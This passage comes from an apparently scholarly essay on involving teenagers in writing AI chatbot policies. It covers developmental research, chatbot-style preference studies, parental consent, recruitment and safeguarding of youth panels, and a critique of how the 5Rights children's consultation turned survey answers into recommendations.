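Finally, children's judgement improves with practice, and helping to write rules gives them some. Brighouse accepts this and says adults should regularly put children in positions where they can develop competence, while limiting the risks. But this doesn't give children a right to the final decision or show that the rule will be any better. It is a strong reason for schools to involve pupils, because schools exist to teach them, but more of a side benefit for a company choosing a dozen teenagers for a council.

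### Whether minors' judgement is good enough

Developmental psychology offers less support than one might expect for the objection that minors are too immature to help write rules. In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Colombia, Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States.

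Each person attended a two-hour session. Three tasks measured cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking: repeating digits backwards, a working-memory test, and naming as many words as possible in a minute. Four others measured psychosocial maturity, roughly the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. These were a questionnaire on resisting peer influence, choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, a gambling game in which some decks of cards lose in the long run, and a puzzle in which researchers timed the pause before the first move.

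Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose steeply until about 16 and changed little afterwards, while psychosocial maturity was still rising after 18. They call this difference a "maturity gap" and recommend two legal age boundaries. One, perhaps at 16, would cover decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion. The other, at 18 or later, would cover decisions where those are likely to interfere. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*, a review of this research, describes an earlier study of more than 900 people with similar results, in which self-control in the company of peers was among the abilities that matured late.

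The pattern did not hold in every country. Cognitive capacity levelled off around 16 everywhere except Jordan, but psychosocial maturity showed no significant age trend in Jordan or Kenya, and in Colombia it declined after the mid-twenties. Across the whole sample, age accounted for only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so a person's age is a poor guide to their self-control. The study also recruited participants in cities and compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up.

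A teenager's judgement depends on the setting, which matters for AI rules. Suppose a 16-year-old spends an afternoon reading a draft rule on how long a companion chatbot should keep a conversation going. She has time, and nothing she wants right then depends on the answer. Now suppose it is one in the morning, she has had a fight with a friend, and she is talking to the chatbot and doesn't want to stop. Based on the evidence from Icenogle and colleagues, she may reason about as well as an adult in the afternoon but be worse than most adults at closing the app at night. Her trouble at night is a reason to have the rule, but it doesn't justify keeping her out of the meeting about it, and she might well support a limit that she would resent when it applied to her.

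A workshop isn't necessarily calm. Other teenagers are in the room, the company may be paying, and an enthusiastic product manager may be presenting the draft. The ability to resist peer influence matures late, so a show of hands is probably a bad way to find out what 15-year-olds think. Asking each of them to write down an answer before the discussion would be closer to the conditions in which they reason well.

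The study can't show that 16-year-olds are good at writing rules. Repeating digits backwards differs from predicting how a rule will affect a teenager with an eating disorder, or noticing that a company could comply with it and change nothing. None of the tasks tested knowledge of AI or the ability to weigh other people's interests against one's own. "Adult level" refers to the performance of ordinary people in their twenties, not of people who write behaviour policies. The results remove one reason for excluding older teenagers, that they can't yet reason like adults. They are weaker support for including 13-year-olds, whose cognitive capacity was still rising quickly. But a 13-year-old needs much less capacity to give a useful opinion than to make the decision, and the principle of evolving capacities allows adults to give that opinion less weight without ignoring it.

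### When teenagers want something that may harm them

Teenagers who reason well can still want things that are bad for them. Companion chatbots are the clearest example, because the features that make them pleasant to use may also create dependence.

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two chatbot conversations to 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. In both, a pupil complained that classmates had ignored their ideas in a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the pupil to speak to them. One chatbot had a "relational" style, with lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens". The other had a "transparent" style, which was kind but more impersonal, and it stated that AI doesn't experience feelings. Excluding adolescents who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure, 67% preferred the relational style and 14% the transparent one, so the relational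 chatbot would have won a vote by almost five to one. The rest liked both equally.

Adolescents who preferred the relational style reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. Kim and colleagues conclude that relational chatbots may appeal most to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents, who may be at greater risk of relying on them emotionally. If so, building the chatbots teenagers say they want would be a bad way to protect the most vulnerable among them.

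This is a serious objection, though the study supports it less firmly than the summary suggests. On the anxiety scale, where the reference population averages 50, adolescents who preferred the relational style averaged 51 and those who preferred the transparent style averaged 45. The first group was therefore about as anxious as average, and the second was calmer than average. The adolescents also read conversations instead of having them, and the researchers didn't measure harm. Perhaps most importantly, parents preferred the relational style too, by 53% to 29%, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they were choosing for their child or for themselves. If majority preference is a poor basis for this rule, that applies to parents' preferences as well as children's.

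A company that consults teenagers doesn't have to give them what they like. Brighouse says an adult who has found out what a child wants must then work out whether it would serve the child's interests, and must sometimes act against the child's own assessment. Knowing that lonely teenagers are drawn to a chatbot that professes to care, and why, is valuable for making that judgment.

Many teenagers also support limits on AI. In the four European countries, Della Volpe and colleagues found that 73% of teenagers supported safety testing before companies release AI tools to their age group, and 68% supported age verification, which would restrict their own access. Supporting a safeguard in a questionnaire is easy, and a teenager can sincerely favour age checks and still lie about their age to get past one. But the contrast with the chatbot experiment suggests that answers depend a lot on whether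 teenagers are asked for a preference, such as which chatbot they would rather talk to, or for a judgement about what the rule should be for people their age. Adults who want help with rules should mostly ask for that kind of judgement.

### Parents' authority

Parents have a better claim than a technology company to decide what a 13-year-old may do, because they know the child and will deal with the consequences. One might therefore object that a company should not negotiate rules with children when it could ask their parents.

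Surveys suggest that parents and teenagers want different rules for using AI in schoolwork. In *Teens Say They Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments*, Klein (2026) reported on two surveys conducted for Common Sense Media in November 2025, one of 1,100 Americans aged 12 to 17 and one of 1,244 parents. Of the young people, 52% said that using AI for school assignments was innovative and that schools should encourage it, while 34% said it was unethical and should have consequences. Among parents, 32% wanted to encourage it and 52% thought it unethical. Della Volpe and colleagues found nearly the same split in Europe, where 49% of teenagers were for encouraging it and 49% of parents were against.

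The American survey question was narrower than the disagreement about AI "in the classroom" that Reed (2026) describes in *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* A parent who objects to an essay written with a chatbot might be happy with an AI tutor in a maths lesson. The surveys also sampled parents and children separately, so they can't show how often a parent and child in the same home disagree.

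A school that asked only parents would hear the opposite of what most of its pupils think, so it couldn't claim to have heard the pupils through them. This doesn't show that the pupils are right, since they have an obvious interest in easier homework. Common Sense Media (2026) also found some agreement between the generations, with three in four parents and three in four young people supporting government oversight of AI.

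Another reply, which doesn't depend on any survey, is that asking teenagers about a general rule takes no authority away from their parents. Brighouse compares adults' authority over children to that of a judge in a courtroom, who must use it for its intended purpose. Parents have to use theirs in the child's interests, and they share responsibility for children with other adults and the state. A mother who thinks a chatbot is bad for her son can still delete it, whatever the company's youth council recommended.

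### Who answers for the result

Some people who care about children worry that involving minors will make it easier for companies to avoid responsibility. If a company asks teenagers to help write a rule and the rule fails, it can point out that teenagers approved it. Finding the dangers in a product is the manufacturer's job, and a 15-year-old who misses one shouldn't share the blame.

Brighouse makes a similar point about adults in general. He writes that treating children's views as authoritative "lets adults off the hook", because it spares them the harder work of finding out what children need. The remedy is for the company to keep both the decision and the liability for it. Teenagers can say that a warning sounds patronising or that a safeguard is easy to avoid, but the company shouldn't ask them to certify that the product is safe, and their agreement shouldn't count in its defence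 if somebody gets hurt. Fischer and colleagues' proposal is compatible with this, since they say that policymakers also need mental health professionals and ethicists, and that young people should have compensation and safeguards.

A company may also involve teenagers mainly for publicity. Such tokenism can do more harm than wasting their time, because a youth council lends legitimacy to rules that its members may have had no chance to change. Parents and legislators who hear that a company "worked with teens" may then examine the rules less closely, which would make a sham council worse than none.

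The usual answer to the objection that companies can use youth participation as cover is that it only counts against bad participation. That is true, but not very reassuring when the company decides which participation is good. A better test is whether the company publishes what it asked, what the young people said and what it did in response. If it won't, outsiders have no reason to give it credit. Expert advice can also serve as cover, but people don't usually conclude that companies should stop consulting experts. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation helped to launch the Youth AI Safety Institute, which later rated OpenAI's teen product an unacceptable risk. That published rating is better evidence of the institute's independence than a statement claiming it would be.

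### Three ways to divide the decision

Most proposals for protecting minors who use AI give the leading role to experts or parents. A third approach lets young people help make some decisions but not others. The three approaches are easiest to compare on a single rule, such as whether a chatbot may tell a lonely 15-year-old "I'm here for you".

Under expert-led protection, specialists decide what is safe and test whether products comply. Reed, who works for Common Sense Media, compares AI to other products that children use. He says that deaths from burning children's clothes fell from one a week to two a year within ten years of the American consumer safety regulator starting to test pyjamas for fire resistance. Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) calls AI companionship unsafe for anyone under 18, so a chatbot presumably shouldn't tell a minor "I'm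 here for you" if that is an offer of companionship.

Having experts set the rules works best when users can't see the danger. Children couldn't tell from wearing pyjamas whether the fabric was flammable, and teenagers can't see how a chatbot behaves across a million conversations. But everyone agrees that burns are bad, and the wearer's opinion doesn't affect whether the fabric catches fire. Judging a chatbot depends partly on knowing how its words come across to a teenager, and whether a cold reply would send that teenager to a worse chatbot. Experts also have to weigh comfort against risk, which isn't a purely technical question.

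Parental control leaves that trade-off to families. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, defends this approach in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). ITIF opposes both banning chatbots for minors and requiring age checks for everyone, and says that solutions to many of the problems "should start with parents". Parents would mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and could then limit time, filter content, adjust privacy settings or restrict flattering language. Each family could decide whether to allow phrases like "I'm here for you". The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill from April 2026, takes a similar approach.

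ITIF is right that the same feature can be good for one child and bad for another, and a parent is often best placed to know. It also says that children's grasp of long-term consequences generally isn't complete until about 15 or 16, which is a fair reason for parents to fill the gap before then. But many parents don't. Della Volpe and colleagues found that fewer than one in five European parents knew much about the safety features in AI products that teenagers might use. In an American survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, Common Sense Media (2026) found that more than four in ten had never had a parent or guardian talk to them about AI safety.

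Parental controls are also only a partial answer, because someone has to choose the defaults for families who never open the settings. Some protections shouldn't depend on a parent. ITIF seems to accept this, since it supports requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

The third approach starts with a safety minimum, meaning a set of protections that young people's preferences can't override. Above the minimum, young people take part in decisions, and their views can change the result. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, doesn't use the term, but describes something close to it. The report comes from everyone.AI, an organisation that works on AI and child development, and draws on a two-day workshop of company staff, child-safety groups and academics. They agreed on seven limits for users under 18:

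- no sexual or romantic framing, including in roleplay
- no encouragement of emotional over-reliance or exclusivity
- no ambiguity about whether the system is human
- no constant agreement that discourages self-reflection
- cautious answers when the system knows little about the user's situation
- firm handling of self-harm and similar subjects, with a clear route to human help
- no tricks to keep a teenager from leaving

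The participants couldn't agree on how warm a chatbot's language should be, when it may speak as if it had intentions, or how protections should change with age. These seem like good questions to ask teenagers, because teenagers wouldn't be overruling a settled expert answer, and because the answers depend partly on how the words feel to someone aged 14 or 17.

A chatbot that says "Only I understand you" clearly falls below the minimum standard, however many teenagers vote to allow it, while ordinary warmth is above it. "I'm here for you" is on the boundary. A group of 15-year-olds could help decide where to draw the line, and they might well reject both of the chatbots that Kim and colleagues tested. Those conversations differed in several ways, so the adolescents who preferred the relational one may have liked its sympathy without caring about the promise to be there forever. A third version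 could keep the sympathy but drop the promise.

This seems the best of the three approaches, at least for older teenagers. It relies on experts where the danger is grave or hard to see, lets parents add their own limits, and gives young people a say on the things they are likely to know about. But it works only if the minimum stays fairly small and precise. "No constant agreement" could rule out anything from shameless flattery to ordinary encouragement, and a company that read all seven limits that broadly would have nothing left to discuss with minors. Too small a minimum would fail to protect lonely teenagers from things that most of their peers enjoy.

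Adults have written most of the minimum protections so far. Young people had some input into the everyone.AI project, but Neugnot-Cerioli concedes that it hasn't yet given them a structural place in its methods and decisions. They could have such a place without the power to lower the protections. Teenagers could propose additions, point out where the wording fails, and ask for the evidence behind a limit they think is too strict. Adults could then change the limit if the evidence turned out to be poor, but not merely because teenagers had asked.

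## Selecting young participants and protecting them

A company that wants 15-year-olds to help decide how warm its chatbot should sound must recruit them, get permission to work with them, and make sure the work doesn't harm them. How it does this largely determines whose views it hears. Few studies of AI describe these steps in detail. Most of the evidence comes from health research, where hospitals and universities often run youth advisory councils, which are standing groups that give non-binding advice.

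### Three ways to find participants

Most organisations advertise for participants and see who responds. In *Research- and health-related youth advisory groups in Canada*, Chan, Scott and colleagues (2021) found 40 such groups and interviewed people from about a dozen. These usually recruited through social media, websites, posters and hospital staff, and half had no formal application.

Open calls often attract people who already like the subject. For *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), researchers asked teenagers in an American city to look for harmful behaviour in AI systems. They invited anyone aged 13 to 17 who was interested and said that applicants needed no experience with AI. But they recruited partly through after-school science and technology programmes, and at least 14 of the 17 participants had some background in computing. Fifteen were girls, because one of the programmes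 worked on gender representation.

An open call can also fail to attract enough people. Laestadius, Hamad and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying the Voices of Youth for Equity in Wellness and Technology Research*, describe a one-week online board for teenagers of colour in the American Midwest. The organisers wanted seven or eight members, received 12 applications and ended up with four. Cold calls to youth organisations didn't help. Most members came through organisations where the team already knew someone or through a notice on a university website.

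Nomination by a charity or school can reach young people who would never answer an advertisement, such as those in care or those who have been groomed online. It also keeps an adult they trust nearby if the work upsets them. The drawback is that adults choose who takes part, and a head teacher who has to send two pupils to advise a technology company will probably send two who make the school look good. Organisers can combine nomination with open advertising. A health research group in Sydney, described in *Guiding, sustaining and growing the public involvement of young people*, put out an open call and also went through youth organisations. It invited all 21 people who replied, eight of whom had come through the organisations.

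In random selection, the organiser draws names from a list, such as a school roll, so neither enthusiasts nor the head teacher decide who is invited. The organiser may adjust the draw so that the group matches the population in age or income. Chan and colleagues mention no group that used random selection. The method requires a list, which a company may not have. Those who accept an invitation are still partly self-selected, but the organiser knows how many refused.

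A small random panel can also easily miss rare experiences. If one teenager in 20 has had a harmful experience with a chatbot, a random panel of 12 has a 54% chance (0.95 to the power of 12) of including none of them. A company should draw a large random sample if it wants to know how many teenagers dislike a rule, but go to a charity that works with teenagers who have harmed themselves if it wants to know how the rule affects them.

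Confident and well-educated people tend to be overrepresented, whatever the method. *Barriers and Facilitators to The Involvement of Under-Represented Children and Young People* (Perowne, Rowe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of mental health research that involved people aged 8 to 25. The most common barriers included lack of time, rules about age and consent, and adults who dominated the discussion, each reported in seven studies. Language was a barrier in six studies, and poor internet access or equipment in four.

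The most recent large survey of youth council members covers only adults. *Insights from the young people who serve on youth advisory councils* (Gebrekristos, Pagán and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 154 current and former members in Africa, aged 18 to 30. About 65% had finished university, while only 16% of Africans aged 18 to 25 have completed any post-secondary education. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which probably exaggerates the difference.

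### What an application form does

An organiser can exclude many people without meaning to. *Lessons Learned with a Triad of Stakeholder Advisory Boards* describes a Californian health study whose youth board had "no formal exclusion criteria". But members had to be 13 to 17, have stable internet access and a phone that could receive texts, and bring a signed parental consent form. They were also asked to commit for 18 months.

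Suppose a company wants advice on whether its chatbot should alert parents when a user mentions self-harm. It posts an application form in English for ages 13 to 17, with a space for a parent's signature. In one city, 1,000 children aged 10 to 17 use the chatbot. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Children it removes | Children left | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 13 or over | 250 | 750 | Younger children who use the chatbot despite its age limit |
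| Can complete a form in English | 150 | 600 | Recent immigrants and others who write English poorly |
| Has a parent's signature | 300 | 300 | Children whose parents object or never reply, children in care, and those who don't want to ask |

Children in care drop out because the adult they live with may have no legal power to sign the consent form, and the official who does may take weeks. Some of the children who don't want to ask a parent for consent have been harmed by AI. A girl whose chatbot drew her into sexual roleplay might have a lot to tell the company, but she would first have to explain to her father why she wanted to apply. Other parents may have found out about the harm and banned chatbots altogether.

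Suppose that 60% of the 300 remaining children support the alert, but only 30% of the 300 who couldn't get a signature do, because more of them fear their parents' reaction. Support among all 600 is then 45%. The company would hear that most teenagers want the alert, when most of those old enough to apply and able to read the form oppose it. Choosing the panel at random from the applicants wouldn't help, because the signature requirement would already have excluded most of the opponents.

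### Consent and assent

Researchers usually need a parent's legal consent and the minor's assent, meaning the minor's own agreement to take part. Parental consent can be opt-in (or "active"), where the child can take part only if the parent says yes, or opt-out (or "passive"), where the child can take part unless the parent says no.

*Safeguarding in adolescent mental health research* (Randhawa, Wood and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison among pupils aged 11 and 12 in which 41% of parents gave opt-in consent and 96% gave opt-out consent. In the most deprived fifth of families, the figures were 31% and 98%. Most parents who didn't give opt-in consent had therefore just not returned the form, rather than refused.

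It is harder to predict how this changes the views in the sample. In *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition*, Koning and van der Rijst (2026) followed 691 Dutch pupils whose school switched from opt-out to opt-in consent between two surveys about alcohol. Only 51% took part in the second. The missing pupils drank more and had parents with less strict rules about alcohol, but they were older, more often girls and more often in higher-level education. Koning and van der Rijst concluded that the missing pupils weren't particularly an at-risk group. Some of these pupils were 16 or over and may have declined for themselves. Still, losing older teenagers is a problem for a consultation on AI rules, because the principle of evolving capacities gives their views the most weight.

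A signed consent form is also weaker evidence than it seems that a parent agreed. In a South African study cited in *Changes to the law on consent in South Africa*, 94% of parents apparently gave opt-in consent, but follow-up interviews found that only 65% had received the letter and form. *Recruiting Teenage Participants for an Online Security Experiment* (2024) reports that researchers in the United States contacted parents first because they expected many teenagers to pose as their own parents. This prevents forged consent, but it lets a parent refuse before the teenager has heard of the study.

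The ethics boards that approve research on people, called institutional review boards at American universities, sometimes waive parental consent. *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025) is an interview study of teenagers who moderated communities on Discord, a chat platform. At first, each teenager had to email proof of a parent's consent. Many dropped out because they didn't want their parents to know about their moderating, and a few warned that the study would end up with privileged teenagers who had supportive parents. After nine interviews, the board let 13- to 17-year-olds take part without parental consent because the risk was minimal and the researchers collected no identifying information.

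Parents' views on consent seem to depend on the kind of research. Van Woudenberg, Rozendaal and Buijzen (2023), in *Parents' perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research*, showed 156 parents videos of research in classrooms. Parents generally considered opt-in consent more appropriate, but for secondary pupils they rated opt-out consent about as highly for some types of research, including questionnaires. By that standard, opt-out consent would probably be acceptable for a school survey on the wording of break reminders, but not for a session on how chatbots answer suicidal teenagers.

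Assent can become a formality when children's friends are about to take part, because it is hard to say no. For *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), children at an American summer camp tried to identify which players in a group chat were AI. Their parents had already consented by email, and the children gave assent on site before the game began. Randhawa and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving pupils who withdrew from a classroom survey another task, so that their classmates wouldn't notice.

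### Briefing, safeguarding and confidentiality

Young advisers often arrive unprepared. According to Chan and colleagues, most of the Canadian groups gave new members no formal training, and one organiser said poorly prepared members participated less in the discussion. Young advisers quoted in *Benefits, barriers and recommendations for youth engagement in health research* asked for background information and explanations of the terms in advance. For a session on a chatbot rule, this would mean sending them the draft rule, a few examples of what the chatbot would do under it, and a plain statement of what the company is still willing to change.

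A briefing can also influence participants' opinions. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, only one teenager raised bias as a possible harm before the lesson on it, and her example was one that the same researchers had shown at another programme more than six months earlier. An organiser who wants to know what teenagers notice for themselves should ask them before explaining what adults worry about.

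Safeguarding, the protection of participants from harm during the work, has to begin before anyone is in trouble. Randhawa and colleagues studied phone rules in English secondary schools using a survey that included a question about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. In the first two schools, 24% of pupils reported having such thoughts in the previous fortnight. The team had planned to notify schools within two weeks, but switched to telling each school's safeguarding lead on the same day, in person and then by encrypted email. It also stopped collecting data on Fridays so that no pupil would have to wait through a weekend, and appointed its own safeguarding lead.

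A company that asks teenagers about chatbots and loneliness should expect disclosures like those in this survey, although the survey was not about AI. Such disclosures are harder to handle on an online panel, because its members may live in a dozen countries and no school staff are nearby to help. The company would need a trained adult on each call and a local contact for every member.

Safeguarding limits the confidentiality researchers can promise, which affects what teenagers will disclose. *Observational research with adolescents* cites a study in which only 1% of 12- to 17-year-olds would report suicidal thoughts if researchers were going to tell their parents, fewer than would under a promise of confidentiality. The honest course is to explain the limits first and accept that some will say less. For *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (2024), researchers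 stated in the consent form that they had to report child abuse if a minor was in imminent danger, and they obtained a US government certificate that protects research data from subpoena.

*Practicing Information Sensibility* (2023) always had two adults present at interviews with minors, which protects the minor from misconduct and the interviewer from false accusations. But another adult's presence may also influence a young person's answers. In *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of teenagers and social media settings, one parent stayed in the room while a 16-year-old was interviewed, and the researchers thought this might have influenced the teenager's answers.

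A company may have nobody checking any of this. The organisations behind *Practicing Information Sensibility* didn't require approval from an ethics board, although they ran their own review. When Laestadius and colleagues asked their university's board about the youth panel, it decided that the work wasn't human subjects research. That makes sense, since the teenagers were advisers. But it means that a youth council can discuss the same upsetting topics as a research study without any outside review of the council's work.

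### When the test material is harmful

Testers find out whether a chatbot will produce sexual or violent content, or encourage self-harm, by trying to make it do so. A 15-year-old tester who succeeds has to read the result. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) cites research showing that repeated exposure to such content has psychologically harmed adult crowd workers and content moderators. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) looks to the habits of actors, therapists and war photographers, who also do distressing work, for ways to protect testers. These are all working adults, and there is little reason to think that teenagers would cope better. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve an experiment that exposed teenagers to such content to find out.

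The simplest precaution is to restrict what minors may test. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, participants could enter only prompts suitable for school. They still found misinformation and stereotypes, but such a restriction rules out testing most of what behaviour policies for teenagers cover, including sexual roleplay and self-harm. It also didn't shield participants from everything. A 14-year-old who typed "why is my" into a search bar was uncomfortable with the suggestion "why is my wife yelling at me?"

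Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Vulnerable to Resilient*, used role-play to study how teenagers respond to cybergrooming, in which someone builds a minor's trust online for sexual purposes. The researchers took ten extracts from old grooming conversations, used an AI model to modernise the language, and toned down the sexual content. For each extract, participants wrote one reply they thought would put them at risk and one they thought would keep them safe.

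Volunteers saw the most sensitive extract before signing up, and parents reviewed all ten before consenting. The extracts ran from mild to sensitive so that participants could stop before reaching the most sensitive ones. Teenagers filled in the survey without a researcher watching, so they could quit freely.

Schools wouldn't help with recruitment, and many parents hesitated. The study received 392 initial responses, many of them fraudulent, and ended up with 23 teenagers. Thirteen of them said they had experienced unwanted sexual solicitation online, so organisers of such studies can't assume the material is new to participants.

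Zhang and colleagues deliberately asked for single replies instead of a live conversation. This protected the teenagers, but grooming can take from days to years, and one reply shows little about how trust gradually makes someone less cautious. Single replies would also show little about emotional dependence on a chatbot, which builds up over many conversations too.

Young participants can read prepared transcripts, such as the two that Kim and colleagues showed to adolescents, instead of using a live system. Adults can check the transcripts beforehand, and everyone judges the same text. But a teenager reading somebody else's conversation may not feel drawn in by it, and can't steer it towards a failure that the adults hadn't thought of.

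The last substitute is to use adults. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026), researchers posed as minors on their own account, so no child saw the test conversations. This works for checking whether an alert reaches a parent, but less well for finding out how a chatbot treats real teenagers, because adults don't write like them. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of several existing safety tests.

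Cha and colleagues instead asked 19 social workers, therapists and other professionals to judge chatbots' answers to invented messages from young people in trouble. They chose professionals partly because requiring parental consent tends to exclude the young people at highest risk. In one scenario, a 14-year-old wanted gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and the professionals were alarmed that a chatbot could miss the danger. One professional warned that a child who didn't see such a relationship as abusive would never call a helpline with "sexual assault" in its name.

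That observation is valuable, and getting it didn't require a teenager to read the exchange. But it is an adult's prediction of what a child would do. Each exchange was also a single question and answer, so the professionals couldn't see how a longer conversation would have gone.

Consulting parents is a weaker substitute for consulting teenagers. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), 24 parents reacted to computer-generated exchanges between children and chatbots. This is a good way to learn what parents want, but parents can't comment on uses they don't know about. *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024) found many such uses by analyzing Reddit posts and interviewing seven teenagers and 13 parents.

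Dividing the work is probably the best arrangement. Adults can prompt the chatbot to produce dangerous output, and professionals can judge it. Teenagers can then judge what the chatbot should say instead, such as how to word a refusal or an offer of help, and they would rarely need to see the harmful version to do so.

### Pay and retention

Many youth councils do not pay their members. All the organisers Chan and colleagues interviewed said their members were volunteers, who could get references and a record of volunteer hours. In Gebrekristos and colleagues' survey, 36% of members had been paid, and 57% of those thought the amount was fair.

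When organisers pay participants, the amounts vary. Teenagers in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* got $10 an hour, while Cha and colleagues gave each professional a $75 gift card for an interview of about an hour. But Zhang and colleagues paid teenagers $30 and parents $10 for the same survey, perhaps because teenagers were much harder to find.

Low pay excludes people who need to earn. Laestadius and colleagues offered $100 for five mornings, or roughly $7 an hour. One member joined the calls from a summer job and couldn't always use video or sound. They now recommend considering what members could earn elsewhere. Perowne and colleagues found that prompt payment also helped.

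The conditions attached to payment can be as important as the amount. Laestadius and colleagues paid only participants who attended all five sessions, with exceptions for emergencies. *Real-Time Exposure to Alcohol Content in Digital Media in Adolescents* required youth board members to attend four of six meetings to receive the full $100 a year. An attendance requirement is reasonable for a board that discusses questionnaires. But if a session involves upsetting chatbot output, a teenager who would lose money by leaving isn't really free to leave, so the organiser should pay for the whole session even if the teenager leaves early.

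Keeping members is difficult even with pay. A Canadian project described in *Engaging Youth in the Bipolar Youth Action Project* paid its members, aged 20 to 25, 50 Canadian dollars a meeting and kept seven of 12 for two years, which it considered a good result. At an American children's hospital, the 11 advisers in *A hybrid model for youth engagement in adolescent health studies* stayed for 12 months on average. These projects didn't compare paid and unpaid members, so they can't show how much difference the money made.

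The format of participation may matter as much. *Nothing About Us Without Us* describes an online board for young people with HIV whose live meetings drew between none and a third of the members. When the organisers switched to surveys that members could answer in their own time, between 15% and 83% responded, usually more than had attended the meetings. At first, however, the members had no contact with one another, so they could no longer discuss issues together as a council would.

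### Reporting back

Organisations often skip the feedback that the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child asks for. In Gebrekristos and colleagues' survey, about two-thirds of members considered frequent reporting back extremely important, but only 35% said their organisation always followed up on their recommendations, and another 31% said it sometimes did. One member from Nigeria said the council had drafted an accountability framework to get answers, but the organisation hadn't followed that either.

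These were adults, most with degrees. A 14-year-old is less able to press a company for an answer, so before the first session the company should set a date for its reply. A useful reply would list each recommendation, including the rejected ones, with what the company did about it and why. Reporting back may also help keep people involved, since the most active advisers at the American children's hospital said that seeing their suggestions put into practice motivated them to continue.

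Privacy rules can make it hard to report back to participants, because an organiser who deletes every name and address after the session can no longer contact them. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* asked its adult participants whether they were willing to be contacted again, kept the email addresses of those who agreed separate from the interview data, and deleted the other addresses.

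## Consultations and youth bodies run by public institutions

5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI* (2026) used an anonymous questionnaire to survey 1,128 children aged 10 to 17 in 49 countries. It turned their answers into eight recommendations for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and campaigners in Geneva in July 2026. The organisers kept no names or addresses, so they can't write back to the children, but the children can follow what happens next on a website.

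Another 13 children and young people made up the Reference Group, which was much more involved. The organisers based the questions on themes from earlier consultations with children and on the group's suggestions. The group discussed the answers in two sessions with facilitators, picked out the main themes and shaped the recommendations. Staff of the supporting organisations helped draft and edit the text, which the group then reviewed.

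Only the 13 could affect decisions about the report, so only they participated in it, while the other 1,128 supplied data. The 13 were probably close to the sixth rung of Hart's ladder, where adults start a project and share the decisions with children. Citing the recommendations as the views of more than a thousand children relies on how well 13 people and some adult editors understood the answers.

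The 13 participants came from the advisory boards of 5Rights and of the Child and Youth Friendly Governance Project, so they already had some experience with this kind of work. Seven live in Europe, three in Africa, and one each in Argentina, Indonesia and New Zealand. None lives in the United States or China, where the largest AI developers are based. The organisers call them "children and young people", so some may be over 18.

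### What the children answered

Schoolwork was the most common use of AI, at 63%, followed by finding information at 47%. Some used AI for more personal reasons, with 14% talking to it about their feelings and 10% using it to find help when they felt unsafe, scared or uncomfortable. When asked what worried them most, 68% chose fake information and 42% chose the loss of critical thinking. Lost jobs and the use of their private information followed, at 35% each.

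The questionnaire also asked what AI should never be allowed to do. Children could choose more than one answer, and the organisers present the results as seven "red lines":

- create fake images or videos of people (60%)
- have a design that manipulates children or makes them addicted (53%)
- collect personal or private information (53%)
- show children things that make them feel unsafe, scared or uncomfortable (52%)
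- pretend to be someone else (52%)
- target or manipulate children (52%)
- operate without anyone telling children about it (40%)

"Red lines" is a strong term for these results. Only two in five children chose the last of the seven, and the average child chose three or four. But children may also have objected to things they didn't tick. For example, a child who had already ticked one of the two answers about manipulation may have seen no need to tick the other.

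Asked who should make sure that AI is safe and good for children, half of respondents chose the companies that build it. Parents and families came second at 41%, followed by governments (37%), the UN and other international organisations (34%), and schools and teachers (29%). Children came last, at 22%. The results give little support for leaving safety mainly to families or for excluding parents.

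### How answers became recommendations

Comparing the answers with the recommendations shows how much happened in between.

| Subject | What the children answered | What the recommendations contain |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and therapists | 41% said AI should never replace them, the lowest of six figures | AI should never replace them |
| Manipulation | 22% chose it as a main worry, which put it eighth; more than half made it a red line | Children are "particularly concerned" about it |
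| Parents | 41% gave them responsibility for AI safety | Safety should be built in, so that it doesn't fall to parents and children; parents need more support |
| Jobs | 35% worried that AI would replace them | Nothing |
| The environment | 27% worried that AI was bad for it | Nothing |

The change on doctors and therapists matters most for chatbot rules. The organisers note in the body of the report that children were somewhat more open to AI in health advice and mental health support than in family life or friendship. The recommendation omits this difference and lists doctors and therapists with family and friends. A company that read only the recommendation might conclude that children want chatbots kept away from mental health, but the children's answers give much weaker support for that conclusion.

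The summary left out jobs and the environment. The group may have felt that other subjects were more urgent or easier for the UN to act on. It can't have chosen subjects by how many children worried about them, because more worried about the environment than about manipulation. Most of the supporting organisations work on children's rights and protection, and their editors may have favoured the subjects they know. The main text doesn't show whether the 13 or the adults made the choice, which a sentence on each omitted subject would have made clear.

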